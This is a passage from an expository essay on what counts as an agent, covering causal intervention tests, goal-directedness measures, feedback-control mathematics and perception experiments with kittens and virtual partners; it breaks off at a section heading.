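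Choice and effect are more useful conditions, but they can also misclassify systems when judged from a passive record. Let S be the air temperature, and count the stone's temperature as its action. In random weather, the stone has choice in this sense because its temperature depends on past weather as well as the current air temperature, but it has no effect, so the conditions correctly exclude it. In the daily cycle, the stone's temperature also improves a forecast of the air temperature made from a single air reading, so the stone meets both conditions without influencing anything. A thermostat that always responds to a given reading in the same way meets neither condition, although it heats the room.

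### Tests that change the consequences

Setting an output by hand shows whether it has effects, but not whether the system produces it because of those effects. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

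The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it intended 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so trying to go right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left 90% of the time, trying to go right succeeds 30% of the time. A mouse that learns of the change will start trying to go left.

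Kenton and colleagues describe this with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record what happens on one occasion, such as the mouse's move. Mechanism variables record the rules behind those events, such as where the cheese usually is and how the mouse usually responds. The experimenter changes one rule for many trials, gives the mouse time to learn, and checks whether the mouse's rule has changed. The experimenter then repeats the comparison with the mouse's moves cut off from all their effects. A decision-maker's rule should no longer change in response, because its moves make no difference.

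Cutting off the effects rules out the stone. A stronger wind shortens the stone's time constant and so changes the rule by which it responds to the air, but this would happen even if the stone's temperature affected nothing. The pendulum also fails the test, because connecting its swing to a bell or a brake would not change the rule by which it responds to its pivot.

Kenton and colleagues' test also excludes some systems that do control their surroundings. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. They count the thermostat together with its design process as one, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. They apply the same reasoning to an AI system that has stopped learning, and locate the agency in its training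 process.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, the graded measure that Rajcic and Søgaard applied to their cheese-craving stone. The researcher chooses a decision, such as the mouse's move, and a goal, such as getting the cheese. The goal gives a family of predictions, from random movement to perfect pursuit, each as random as its level of success allows. The score is how much better than random guessing the best of these predicts the actual behaviour. In a version without ice, a mouse that can smell the cheese scores 0.28 bits if it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time and 1 bit if it always does.

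A decision that cannot affect the goal scores zero. Every way of behaving achieves the goal equally well, so knowing the goal doesn't help predict the behaviour any better than assuming it is random. The table below applies these tests to the running examples.

| System | Can its output change what it later senses? | Would it respond differently if its effects changed? | Can it score above zero for a goal in its surroundings? |
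|---|---|---|---|
| Stone in a field | No | No | No |
| Pendulum on a powerful motor | No | No | No |
| Unread recording thermometer | No | No | No |
| Thermometer whose reader lights orchard heaters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | Not without its designers | Yes |

These answers ignore negligible back-action. If the motor is weak, the pendulum's swing changes the motion of its pivot, so the answer in the second column becomes "yes" and a positive score becomes possible.

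The tests give different results for the orchard thermometer. Suppose its pen reads "low" on cold nights and "high" on warm ones, and the farmer lights the heaters only when it reads "low". If the goal is to prevent frost without wasting fuel, the pen's behaviour is optimal and scores 1 bit. But if the farmer opened vents instead of lighting heaters, the pen would move as before. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the farmer is the one who adapts, which seems right, since the instrument is the same whether or not anyone reads it.

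### Who chooses the variables?

Someone must decide what to measure before any of these tests can begin. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes. If a model of the orchard includes the heaters but leaves out the farmer's decision, their method can label the heaters as the decision. They also say that grouping variables more coarsely may affect whether the method finds an agent.

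MacDermott and colleagues criticise Kenton and colleagues' method for dividing variables into mechanism and object-level variables without defining what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that a researcher can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the method finds an agent only in the description that includes them. Their own measure avoids this division but requires the ability to try different behaviours in the environment, and they accept that it too depends heavily on the chosen variables.

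The score depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a decision and a goal. The stone in the earlier example matches warm or cold air 90% of the time. If its temperature counts as a decision and matching the air counts as the goal, the stone scores 0.53 bits, which is higher than the score of the mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

Other approaches do not require real effects. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. Under this approach, an observer can consistently interpret even a machine without outputs as influencing hidden states of the world, but such "actions" exist only in the interpretation. For example, the pen of an unread thermometer could be interpreted as controlling an imaginary heater. The interpretation alone cannot reveal that no real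 heater responds, but an experimenter can show this by moving the pen by hand.

Kagan and colleagues object to making agency depend on an observer's frame of reference, because agency would then be a property of the perspective and not of the system. The causal tests depend only partly on perspective, because once the researcher has chosen the variables and a way to change them, the experiment determines whether the output has an effect.

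MacDermott and colleagues suggest leaving a system's own actions out of the goal, because otherwise any deterministic system can get the highest possible score. This rules out the stone's supposed goal of matching the air, but it would also rule out the goal of someone practising a dance step alone, whose aim is the movement itself.

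## How do correlations change when a system controls something?

When a system controls a quantity well, that quantity stops varying with its surroundings, and the system's output varies with them instead. A correlation between a room's temperature and the weather is therefore often a sign that nothing is controlling the temperature.

### A room with and without heating

Suppose the temperature outside a room averages 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Without heating or cooling, the room settles at the outside temperature. Now add a thermostat set to 20 °C that uses proportional control, heating or cooling in proportion to the difference between its reading and the set point.

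Measure all temperatures as deviations from 20 °C. Let D be the outside temperature, P the room temperature and n the sensor's error, which has a standard deviation of 1 degree and is independent of the weather. Let O be the heating or cooling output, expressed as the number of degrees by which it changes the settled room temperature. If D and n change slowly enough for the room to settle, then

P = D + O

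O = −K(P + n)

K is the loop gain. When K = 19, a reading one degree too low produces enough heat to warm the room by 19 degrees. Solving the two equations gives

P = (D − Kn)/(1 + K)

O = −K(D + n)/(1 + K)

If the outside temperature falls to 10 °C and the sensor is accurate, the room settles at 19.5 °C. The reading is then half a degree below the set point, and the heater raises the temperature by 19 times that difference, or 9.5 degrees.

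The room's correlation with the outside is 10/√(100 + K²). The output's correlation with the outside is −10/√101, or about −0.995, whatever the gain.

| | No control | Gain 19 | Gain 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room movement caused by the outside (standard deviation) | 10° | 0.5° | 0.1° |
| Room movement caused by sensor error (standard deviation) | None | 0.95° | 0.99° |
| Correlation of room with outside | 1 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
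| Correlation of output with outside | No output | −0.995 | −0.995 |
| Correlation of room with output | No output | −0.38 | −0.001 |

The correlation falls only because the sensor makes errors. With a perfect sensor, the room would still follow the outside exactly, in movements one twentieth or one hundredth of the size. The correlation would stay at 1. Control always reduces the size of the movements, but the correlation drops once other causes, such as sensor error, account for most of the movement that remains.

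At gain 19, the room temperature shares 0.18 bits with the outside temperature, while the output shares 3.33 bits. A correlation-based test on room temperatures would therefore rank the unheated room above the heated one. The result also depends on which thermometer the observer reads. The thermostat's reading is P + n, which equals (D + n)/(1 + K), so its correlation with the outside temperature is still 0.995. For an accurate second thermometer on the same wall, the correlation would be 0.47.

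### Zero correlation between cause and effect

Under integral control, the output keeps changing for as long as there is an error. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple case with the set point at zero:

dO/dt = −kP

P = O + D

The disturbance D varied smoothly and randomly over about a second, and the controller, with k = 100, could respond in about a hundredth of a second. Over a run of 1,000 seconds, the output's correlation with D was −0.999, even though the controller did not sense D. The output's correlation with the controlled quantity P was only 0.002, although P drives the output and the output acts directly on P. The correlation between P and D was 0.043, which is indistinguishable from zero for signals this slow.

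The first equation explains the zero correlation between P and the output. It makes P proportional to the output's rate of change, and a bounded quantity is uncorrelated with its own rate of change over a long enough record. For any smoothly varying x, the average of x·dx/dt between times a and b is

[x(b)² − x(a)²] / [2(b − a)]

If x ends where it began, this average is exactly zero. If x only stays bounded, the numerator stays bounded while the denominator grows, so the average shrinks towards zero. The average rate of change also shrinks towards zero, so the correlation does too. Intuitively, the output rises through any given level about as often as it falls through it.

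Mutual information between simultaneous readings doesn't reveal the connection, because the simulated signals are Gaussian, so zero correlation means independence. Measures that use successive readings, such as directed information, can reveal it, but only if the readings come faster than the signals change.

Many methods of inferring causes from data assume faithfulness, which means that a causal influence leaves some correlation behind. The usual defence is that two influences would cancel exactly only by coincidence. Kennaway argues that a controller cancels them as part of its normal operation, so changing its settings slightly or collecting more data doesn't remove the cancellation. In another simulation, an observer could measure 90% of the disturbance's variance. The sum of the measured part and the output had a correlation of only 0.13 with P, because the unmeasured part was about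 seven times larger than the movements of P.

But zero correlation is not evidence of control. The current into a capacitor is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage across it, so current and voltage are uncorrelated even when a power supply sets the voltage and the voltage fully determines the current. The torque and angle of the pendulum driven at its natural frequency are also uncorrelated. Kennaway also found zero correlation between output and P when the disturbance changed ten times faster than the controller could respond, so the controller could do little to oppose it.

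### Powers's test for a controlled variable

A record of a well-controlled quantity shows little, since the quantity barely moves. *Living Control Systems*, a paper on honeybee behaviour, even says that a controlled variable can be identified only by disturbing it. In its example, the knee jerk, the doctor's hammer stretches a thigh muscle, and the muscle contracts against the stretch, making the leg kick.

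William Powers, who developed a theory of behaviour based on feedback control, turned this idea into a procedure called the test for the controlled variable. With a final check added, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a quantity that the system might be controlling.
2. Work out how far a particular disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure the change. If the quantity moves as far as expected, reject the hypothesis and, as *To Mix or Not To Mix?* puts it in its version of the test, form a new one.
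4. If it moves much less than expected, look for an output that changes so as to cancel the disturbance.
5. Block that output. The quantity should now move as far as expected.

The 20 cm stone loses about 1.2 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air. A 6-watt electric heater attached to it should therefore warm it by about 5 degrees, and after ten hours it has. This 5-degree gap remains for as long as the heater is on, so nothing is controlling the stone's temperature or keeping it matched to the air's.

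For the forced pendulum, the candidate controlled variable might be the size of its swing. A pendulum driven gently at its natural frequency swings through an angle inversely proportional to its damping. Without control, attaching a paper vane that doubles the damping should halve the swing, and it does. A parent pushing a child on a swing might push harder to keep the swing the same size, and the test would then trace the control to the parent.

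The experimenter brings a portable cooler into the room that would lower the temperature by 10 degrees if the thermostat were off. At gain 19, the temperature falls by only half a degree. Extra heating makes up the other 9.5 degrees, and when the experimenter switches it off, the room cools by that amount.

The test can also correct the first guess about what is controlled. Kennaway describes how a candle beside a thermostat cools the rest of the room. Suppose the candle would warm the air at the sensor by 2 degrees if the heating stayed the same. At gain 19, the heating drops until the rest of the room is 1.9 degrees cooler and the air at the sensor is only 0.1 degrees warmer. The controlled quantity is therefore the temperature at the sensor, not the temperature of the rest of the room. Someone who noticed only that the furnace burned less whenever the candle was lit might look for a candle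 detector that doesn't exist.

A controller fails the test if the disturbance is too large or too fast for it to counteract. If the heater can add at most 15 degrees, a cooler that removes 40 will still cool the room by 25, and the room will seem almost uncontrolled.

### Passive objects that seem to resist

Thick insulation can make an unheated room look controlled. If the room's time constant is 40 hours and the outside temperature drops by 10 degrees, the room cools by only half a degree in the first two hours, the same amount as the room with the thermostat. But no output opposes the change, and after 40 hours the room has cooled by 6.3 degrees. A portable cooler would reveal the difference sooner, since insulation can't prevent heat from being removed inside the room.

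The expected change has to include ordinary physical losses. An experimenter who forgot that a warm stone loses heat to the air would expect the 6-watt heater to warm it by about 25 degrees in ten hours. The actual 5 degrees would then look like strong opposition.

A ball in a bowl is harder to exclude. A steady sideways push moves it only a little, because gravity opposes the push. Slicing off the sides of the bowl, as in Bedau's objection to Nagel, removes that opposition, so the ball also passes the blocking step. Kennaway contrasts the ball, which stays displaced under a constant disturbance, with an integral controller, which removes the error completely. But the proportional thermostat also leaves an error of half a degree, so this contrast doesn't distinguish it from the ball. Kennaway also requires a control system to draw on a source of energy to hold the quantity in place. This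 requirement is more useful here because it excludes both the ball and a nail that holds a board still. It resembles the requirement that seemed to improve Nagel's account of goal-directed systems.

But a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open can pass even with that requirement. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) uses one as an example of a simple self-stabilising system. Suppose 10 litres a minute flow in and out. Doubling the size of the drain raises the outflow to 20 litres a minute, but the water level falls, the pressure drops, and the outflow returns to 10. If someone blocks this response by topping up the tub to keep the level constant, the outflow stays at 20. The energy comes from the water supply, not from whoever widened the drain.

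The outflow does fail the test if the disturbance is a turn of the tap, because it then rises or falls by the full amount. An observer could answer that the tap is the tub's set point, since turning a thermostat's dial also changes the room temperature by the full amount. But the tap also supplies the water, while the dial supplies none of the heat. The test is therefore clearest when a weak signal directs a separate supply of energy. In other cases, the experimenter has to decide which parts of the mechanism count as opposition and which as part of the expected change.

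### Why fixing a variable can hide control

Disturbing a variable is different from fixing it. Experimenters often fix a variable to find out what depends on it, but if a system controls that variable, fixing it can hide the control.

Weinberger shows this with the Watt governor. If an engine's load increases, perhaps because a mill connects another loom, the engine slows and the governor opens the steam valve further. The engine's speed ω changes according to

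I dω/dt = P₁ − P

where I is the rotational inertia, P₁ the turning force from the steam and P the turning force that the load requires. Once the speed is steady, the left side is zero, so the steam's force matches the load. Nothing in the governor measures the load. Like the thermostat's output and the weather, steam and load are closely correlated because each change in the load briefly upsets the speed.

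Suppose an experimenter uses a powerful motor to hold the engine at exactly one speed while varying the load. The arms stay at one angle and the valve doesn't move, so the steam supply no longer responds to the load, and the motor supplies whatever force is missing. The experimenter could conclude that the governor has nothing to do with matching steam to load. Similarly, if a much stronger second heating system held the room at exactly 20 °C, the thermostat would respond only to its own sensor errors, and the correlation between its output and the outside temperature would go from −0.995 to zero.

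Fixing the speed at several different values would still show how speed affects the valve, which would close further at each higher speed. Moving the valve by hand would then show the other half of the loop, that steam affects speed. But fixing the speed hides how the governor responds to the load, because that response depends on the speed being free to change.

Weinberger argues that many accounts are wrong to say the governor keeps the engine's speed constant. The governor is a proportional controller, so its valve can stay in a new position only if the speed also stays slightly different. In the standard equations, the steady speed is inversely proportional to the square root of a quantity that includes the load, so a 4% rise in that quantity lowers the speed by about 2%. Weinberger proposes that the governor's more important function is to match the steam supply to the load. This describes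 its effect fairly, but the bathtub's outflow also comes to match its inflow, so matching alone doesn't distinguish the governor from the bathtub. The small change in speed is still part of the evidence that the governor controls something.

### How much does feedback add?

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much a controller gains from sensing. They compared feedback control with open-loop control, which acts without sensing, and measured disorder by entropy, or uncertainty in bits.

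Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, so its entropy is one bit. A controller that can't see the switch can't reduce this entropy, because the switch stays equally likely to be on or off whether the controller flips it or leaves it alone. A controller that looks first can flip the switch if it is on and leave it alone if it is off, so the switch always ends up off. The controller has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the information gained and the entropy removed both fall to 0.53 bits.

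The general bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy with feedback, and I(X; C) is the information the controller's state C carries about the system's initial state X. The longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines ΔH_open as the largest reduction that a fixed action could achieve from any initial distribution of states. The definition covers every initial distribution because a sensor reading can leave the controller with one on which a fixed action works unusually well.

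To prove the bound, we treat control after the reading as an open-loop problem. The remaining uncertainty is H(X | C), and the controller can reduce it by at most ΔH_open on average. Without the reading, the final state is at least as uncertain, so the final entropy is at least H(X | C) − ΔH_open. Subtracting this from the initial entropy H(X) gives the bound, because H(X) − H(X | C) is the mutual information between X and C.

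In the room, a fixed amount of heating shifts every possible temperature equally without changing their spread, so ΔH_open is zero. The thermostat's effect on the settled room is the same as reading D + n once and subtracting K/(1 + K) times that reading. The reading carries ½ log₂(1 + 100), or 3.33 bits, about the outside temperature. A gain of 19 reduces the entropy of the room temperature by 3.22 bits. A gain of 100 reaches the bound exactly, and the correlation between the room and the heating output is then zero. This agrees with another result from Touchette and Lloyd, that when every available action changes entropy by the same amount, feedback reaches the bound only if the final state shares no information with the controller. Any correlation left between them means the controller could have made better use of its reading.

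Entropy can fall without feedback. Insulation that shrinks every temperature deviation to a tenth of its size removes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, without a sensor. In the formula, this reduction is part of ΔH_open. Sensing is needed when the available actions cannot shrink the spread by themselves. If every action on a chaotic system doubles the gap between neighbouring states at each step, a controller needs at least one bit of information about the state per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

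The bound covers one round of sensing and acting. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for several rounds is very weak, and adding up the information from each round can give a limit that some strategies exceed, because the sum leaves out what the controller retains from earlier measurements. The bound also concerns only how spread out the states are, not whether they are the desired ones. A room that a faulty thermostat holds at 35 °C can have as little entropy as one held at 20 °C.

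## What speaks for requiring an agent to act back on the world?

Most definitions of agency require an agent to affect its surroundings. Some people defend this requirement by arguing that acting means making a difference, so a system that changes nothing does not act. Others argue that a system can correct its mistakes only if the results of its behaviour affect it, or that an agent acts in order to change what it will sense later. A stone in a field meets none of these conditions, but other systems meet some and not others. A garden sprinkler on a timer makes a difference to the lawn but does not correct its mistakes. A thermometer in a thimbleful of hot water changes its own next reading by cooling the water, yet few people would say that it acts.

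### Acting as making a difference

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start from ordinary usage. People say that the sun rises, but rising is something the sun does only metaphorically. An agent is a source of activity, whereas other things only undergo the effects of outside forces. They complain that most earlier definitions use words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them, and so cannot be used to tell whether a given system is an agent.

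Their own definition has three conditions. Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by producing its own membrane. Interactional asymmetry means that the system itself modulates its exchange with the environment. Normativity means that it does so according to a norm that comes from its own organisation, such as what it needs to stay alive. They apply the conditions to five examples:

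| System | Does it maintain itself as an individual? | Does it modulate the exchange? | Does the exchange serve a norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the water benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

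Only the bacterium is an agent in these examples. The cell and the kitten both get what they need, but neither brings it about. The cell does affect its surroundings, since the fluid outside becomes more concentrated as water enters the cell. On this account, two-way influence is therefore not enough for action.

It is harder to say what modulating an exchange involves. Barandiaran and colleagues reject a definition based on who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird supplies very little. They also doubt that statistical measures of influence are enough. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way after the first instant, and gravity and air resistance dominate both descents. They propose these equations instead:

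dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment. Q is the set of conditions under which they interact, and p is a part of Q that the system can change. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third is asymmetric because the system's state changes the conditions during some interval T. The diver, for example, briefly contracts the leg muscles and goes from standing on rock to falling freely.

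The third equation doesn't require an effect on the driver. Suppose someone coats the stone with a paint that turns white above 30 °C. The stone then absorbs less sunlight on hot afternoons and darkens again as it cools. Its state repeatedly changes a condition of its exchange with the sun, but it has no more effect on the weather than before. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the sunshine causes the change, but a bacterium's surroundings also prompt its changes of direction. Their other two conditions exclude the painted stone more clearly, because it doesn't maintain itself and nothing goes wrong for it if it gets too hot.

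A tortoise that walks into the shade likewise changes how much sunlight reaches it without changing the sunshine itself. The full definition does require a loop, because how an agent regulates its exchanges with its environment must help sustain the agent. But this loop can run through the tortoise's body temperature and survival without involving the weather.

The argument for self-made boundaries is less convincing. Barandiaran and colleagues reason that if an observer has to draw an agent's boundary, someone else has to draw the observer's, and so on without end. But the regress stops as soon as one observer is an individual in its own right. That observer could then pick out a robot as an agent, even if the robot doesn't maintain itself. So the regress shows only that some individuals must define themselves, not that every agent must.

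Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (2018), object that the equations assume someone already knows which part is the agent and which conditions it can change. They try to find the agent's boundary from the system's causal structure. Their model has three on/off units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. The sensor influences the motor, which influences the environment, which in turn influences the sensor. An extra link from the motor to the sensor lets the agent alter its own input.

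For the agent alone and for the whole loop, they calculate integrated information, written Φ. This measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and future states disappears when one cuts the system at its weakest point. When the extra link is weak, the whole loop has the higher Φ. When it is strong, the sensor hardly responds to the environment, and the agent alone has the higher Φ. At a strength of about 1.1, the lead passes back and forth between them, which Aguilera and colleagues interpret as the agent opening and closing its loop with the world. They propose a tentative measure of agency:

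A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

Here ΔΦ is the agent's Φ minus that of the whole loop, and the angle brackets denote averages over time. If ΔΦ is always 0.1, A is zero. If it is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, A is 0.1. A system therefore scores zero if its loop is always closed or always cut off. This proposal supports requiring control over the loop rather than a permanently closed loop. Aguilera and colleagues also evolved simulated agents to stay in the lit one of two squares, and found that successful agents were near the same kind of transition when the task was not trivial. Being near the transition may help with that task, but a model of three units is weak evidence about agency in general.

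López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also define biological agency by control of the coupling, but they require anticipation too. An agent has to modulate its exchange with the environment from within and in light of possible futures. They object that accounts based on robust goal-directedness, among which they count the 2009 definition, are too permissive, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat also show stable or recurrent behaviour. This seems unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, who require the norm to come from the system itself, since a thermostat's set point comes from the person who turns the dial. Requiring anticipation does narrow the definition, though, because it would exclude a bacterium that only reacted to present conditions.

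In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) counts an AI system as an agent only if its actions "meaningfully and persistently alter its environment" in ways that something else can observe or measure. The system must also pursue adaptive goals over several steps and keep track of the state of its environment. Bent says that a basic chatbot fails the first requirement because it only maps inputs to outputs. But a person who follows a chatbot's advice may change many things, just as the farmer's heaters give the orchard thermometer an effect on the air. Whether the effect belongs to the chatbot depends on whether the person counts as part of its environment. Bent wants clearer terms for comparing and regulating AI systems, and deliberately avoids the word "agency". The requirement may be useful for that purpose, but it is a convention and gives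 no independent reason to think that agency depends on outside effects.

### Correcting mistakes

One reason to require an agent to act back on the world is that it can then use the results to correct its behaviour. *Feedback is central to agency*, an essay on an internet forum, describes agents as devices that respond to the consequences of their own behaviour and bring the larger system around them to a target state in a wide variety of environments. Its main example is a self-driving car. Engineers can program every turn in advance if they know the exact route and nothing else is on the road, but once there are other vehicles in unknown positions, the car has to adjust its driving to what its sensors detect.

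The traffic example supports sensing more directly than it supports feedback, because a system can sense a disturbance without sensing the results of its own actions. In the heated room from the previous section, a heater that responds only to an outdoor thermometer could replace the thermostat. When the outside temperature falls by 10 degrees, this heater adds enough heat to raise the room by 10 degrees. With perfect calibration, the room doesn't cool at all, whereas the thermostat with a gain of 19 lets it cool by half a degree.

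Feedback is most valuable when the effects of a system's actions are uncertain. Suppose both heaters lose half their power. The room with the outdoor thermometer cools by 5 degrees, because nothing detects that the heater is failing. The thermostat detects the drop in temperature and turns its heater up, so its room cools by only 10/(1 + 9.5), or about 0.95 degrees.

The essay accepts that a system without feedback can succeed in a single known setting. Its argument is therefore strongest for people who already think an agent must succeed in many settings, since hardly any system could do that without feedback to correct it. Someone who thinks agency consists in making choices could agree that feedback makes behaviour more reliable and still deny that an agent needs it.

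The correcting loop also does not have to pass through the outside world. Before it moves, the self-driving car in the essay searches through many possible plans, simulating the results and adjusting the plan until the simulated result is good. The essay counts this search as a feedback loop too, and the search could run with the wheels locked. To show that an agent needs a loop through the world, the argument needs a further premise, presumably that simulations contain errors that only real results reveal. That premise is plausible for a car in traffic, where other drivers react to what it does, but less plausible for a problem that the computer can represent completely.

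Correction doesn't require a plan, either. The essay's example is a tree, which puts less growth into shaded branches, regrows lost limbs and extends its roots towards water. As far as anyone knows, it does this without an internal search. A tree therefore copes with changed conditions much better than the preprogrammed car, although the car seems more like an agent to many people while it is driving.

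### Acting so as to change later sensations

In 1996, after reviewing earlier definitions, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed one that requires an agent to have its own agenda and to act so as to affect what it will sense later. They used the second requirement to exclude a payroll program, which reads in data and prints out payments but doesn't normally affect its own later input. They accepted the thermostat as a very simple agent.

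The difficulty is in the words "so as to". If they mean only that a system's output affects its later input, the thermometer in the thimble meets this part of the definition. The definition then excludes it only because it lacks an agenda, which is the notion that needed explaining.

Franklin and Graesser's wording could also mean that a system behaves as it does because of the effect on its later input. One way to check this is Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A thermostat fails this test by itself and passes only when considered together with its designers, in which case the agenda is theirs. The stricter reading therefore excludes a device that Franklin and Graesser accepted, while under the looser reading, whether a system counts as an agent depends almost entirely on whether it has its own agenda.

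One reason for the requirement is that it separates a single output from a continuing exchange in which each result affects what the system does next. Empowerment quantifies part of this exchange by measuring how much a system's actions could affect its later observations. But it is not obvious why the effect has to return to the agent's own senses. Someone who writes a will acts to bring about events they will never observe. Franklin and Graesser could answer that the writer sees the words appear on the page. This is true, but people can sense some effect of almost any bodily movement they make, so the answer makes the requirement much easier to meet.

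### Kittens, prisms and wheelchairs

Several experiments compare animals or people who control their own stimulation with others who receive similar stimulation without controlling it. These experiments measure what a closed loop contributes to learning or to recognising others. They can't show whether agency requires a loop, because the subjects without control are still agents by any ordinary standard.

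The best-known evidence is a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) places it in the context of Held's wider research. Held and Hein reared ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day on a lit carousel. One kitten of each pair walked freely. Its movements turned the carousel and carried its partner, which couldn't walk, through equivalent scenes. The experimenters then tested both on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop visible beneath one side and a deep drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked climbed down on the shallow side, while their partners chose either side about equally often.

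The carried kitten's view depended on its partner's steps, much as the pendulum's motion depends on the motor. Held proposed that an animal learns to use its eyes by correlating its own movements with the changes in stimulation that follow. The carried kitten received these changes without producing the movements that caused them.

Held's group later had each kitten use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kitten then avoided the deep side when using the first eye but not when using the second. A general fear of moving or a general weakness can't explain this result, because either would have affected the kitten whichever eye it used.

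Experiments with adults gave similar results. Volunteers marked where the corners of a square seemed to be while looking through a prism that shifted everything sideways. They learned to compensate after moving their own hand in view, but not after an experimenter moved it for them. In another experiment, people wearing prisms corrected their sense of direction after walking about, but not after an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. Held's group then let the riders control the wheelchair, but the riders still didn't adapt. Their actions now changed what they saw, so they were in a closed loop, but it was not the loop they used for walking. A closed loop was therefore not enough for this kind of learning, and Held's group concluded that the feedback has to match the behaviour that is adapting.

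Active movement may not be necessary either. Bermejo and colleagues list several studies that found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and some in which people adapted without moving at all. The kitten experiment proved particularly hard to replicate. One team suspected that carried kittens paid less attention to their surroundings. They gave some passive kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Both groups of kittens later distinguished the deep side from the shallow side, whereas kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not.

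The kittens in the cart controlled their own movement, so they fit Held's explanation as well. The kittens that watched toy cars are harder for him to explain, because walking had no part in what they saw. But they could still move their heads, so they were not wholly passive. Bermejo and colleagues argue that activity comes in degrees and has several dimensions, including who starts a movement, who controls it and who monitors it.

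Three claims about activity are easy to confuse. Activity may help learning without being necessary, it may be a necessary cause of learning, or it may be part of what learning is. The toy-car results favour the first claim, at least for depth perception in kittens, while Held's own results favour the second. Neither set of results bears much on the third, because removing movement could reduce learning whether movement is a cause of learning or part of it.

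*Where Is the Action in Perception* reports the suggestion that the carried kittens may have seen depth perfectly well but had not yet learned which movements to make in response. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, takes the kittens, together with similar human studies, as grounds for doubting that animals have passive representations of the world at all, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. Both interpretations are compatible with a kitten walking off the deep side. The carried kitten was also the same kind of animal as its partner, and if it was an agent when it ate or turned its head, it remained one despite spending three hours a day on the carousel.

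### Telling a partner from a copy

A closed loop can also help people recognise one another. In an experiment reported in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, 2009), two blindfolded people in separate rooms each used a computer mouse to move a point along the same invisible line, whose ends were joined. Whenever a person's point met an object, they felt a touch on the hand that was either on or off and was the same for every object.

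Each player could meet the partner's point, a stationary object, or a lure that copied the partner's movements at a fixed distance. *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception* calls this lure the partner's "shadow". When a player met the partner's point, both of them felt it, but when a player met the partner's shadow, only that player did. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares the first case to two people looking each other in the eye and the second to looking at someone who is looking away. The players knew there was a moving object besides the partner, but not that it copied anyone's movements.

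The shadow is an almost pure one-way driven system. Bob's movements determine its position completely, and nothing that Alice does to it affects Bob. A recording of its movements would match a recording of Bob's apart from the fixed distance, so no test based on those movements alone could distinguish the two.

The players clicked the mouse when they thought they had met the other person. About 66% of their clicks followed contact with the partner, 23% contact with the shadow and 11% contact with the stationary object. But the partner also accounted for about 52% of all contacts, compared with 15% for the shadow and 33% for the stationary object. Dividing the share of clicks by the share of contacts gives about 1.3 for the partner and 1.5 for the shadow. So once players had touched something, they were no better than chance at telling the partner from the shadow.

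Players clicked on their partner more often because they met their partner more often. A player who feels a touch tends to turn back to find its source. When two players meet, both turn back, so they keep meeting. When Alice meets Bob's shadow, Bob feels nothing and moves on, so Alice soon loses it. Players can recognise the stationary object by returning to the same place.

Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka used simulated robots to examine the same task in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction*. One possible explanation is that each player is sensitive to whether the other responds. Another is that an encounter between two responsive players simply lasts longer. The click rates favour the second explanation. They also show why it matters that the loop is closed on both sides, because neither player could keep the encounter going alone.

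This is good evidence that interaction can reveal responsiveness that correlation misses. But a simple program that reversed direction at every touch would probably also produce lasting encounters. Bob is also no less of an agent when Alice is touching his shadow instead of him. He is exploring the line with the same purpose in both cases, and only Alice's access to him has changed.

### Neurons in a simulated game

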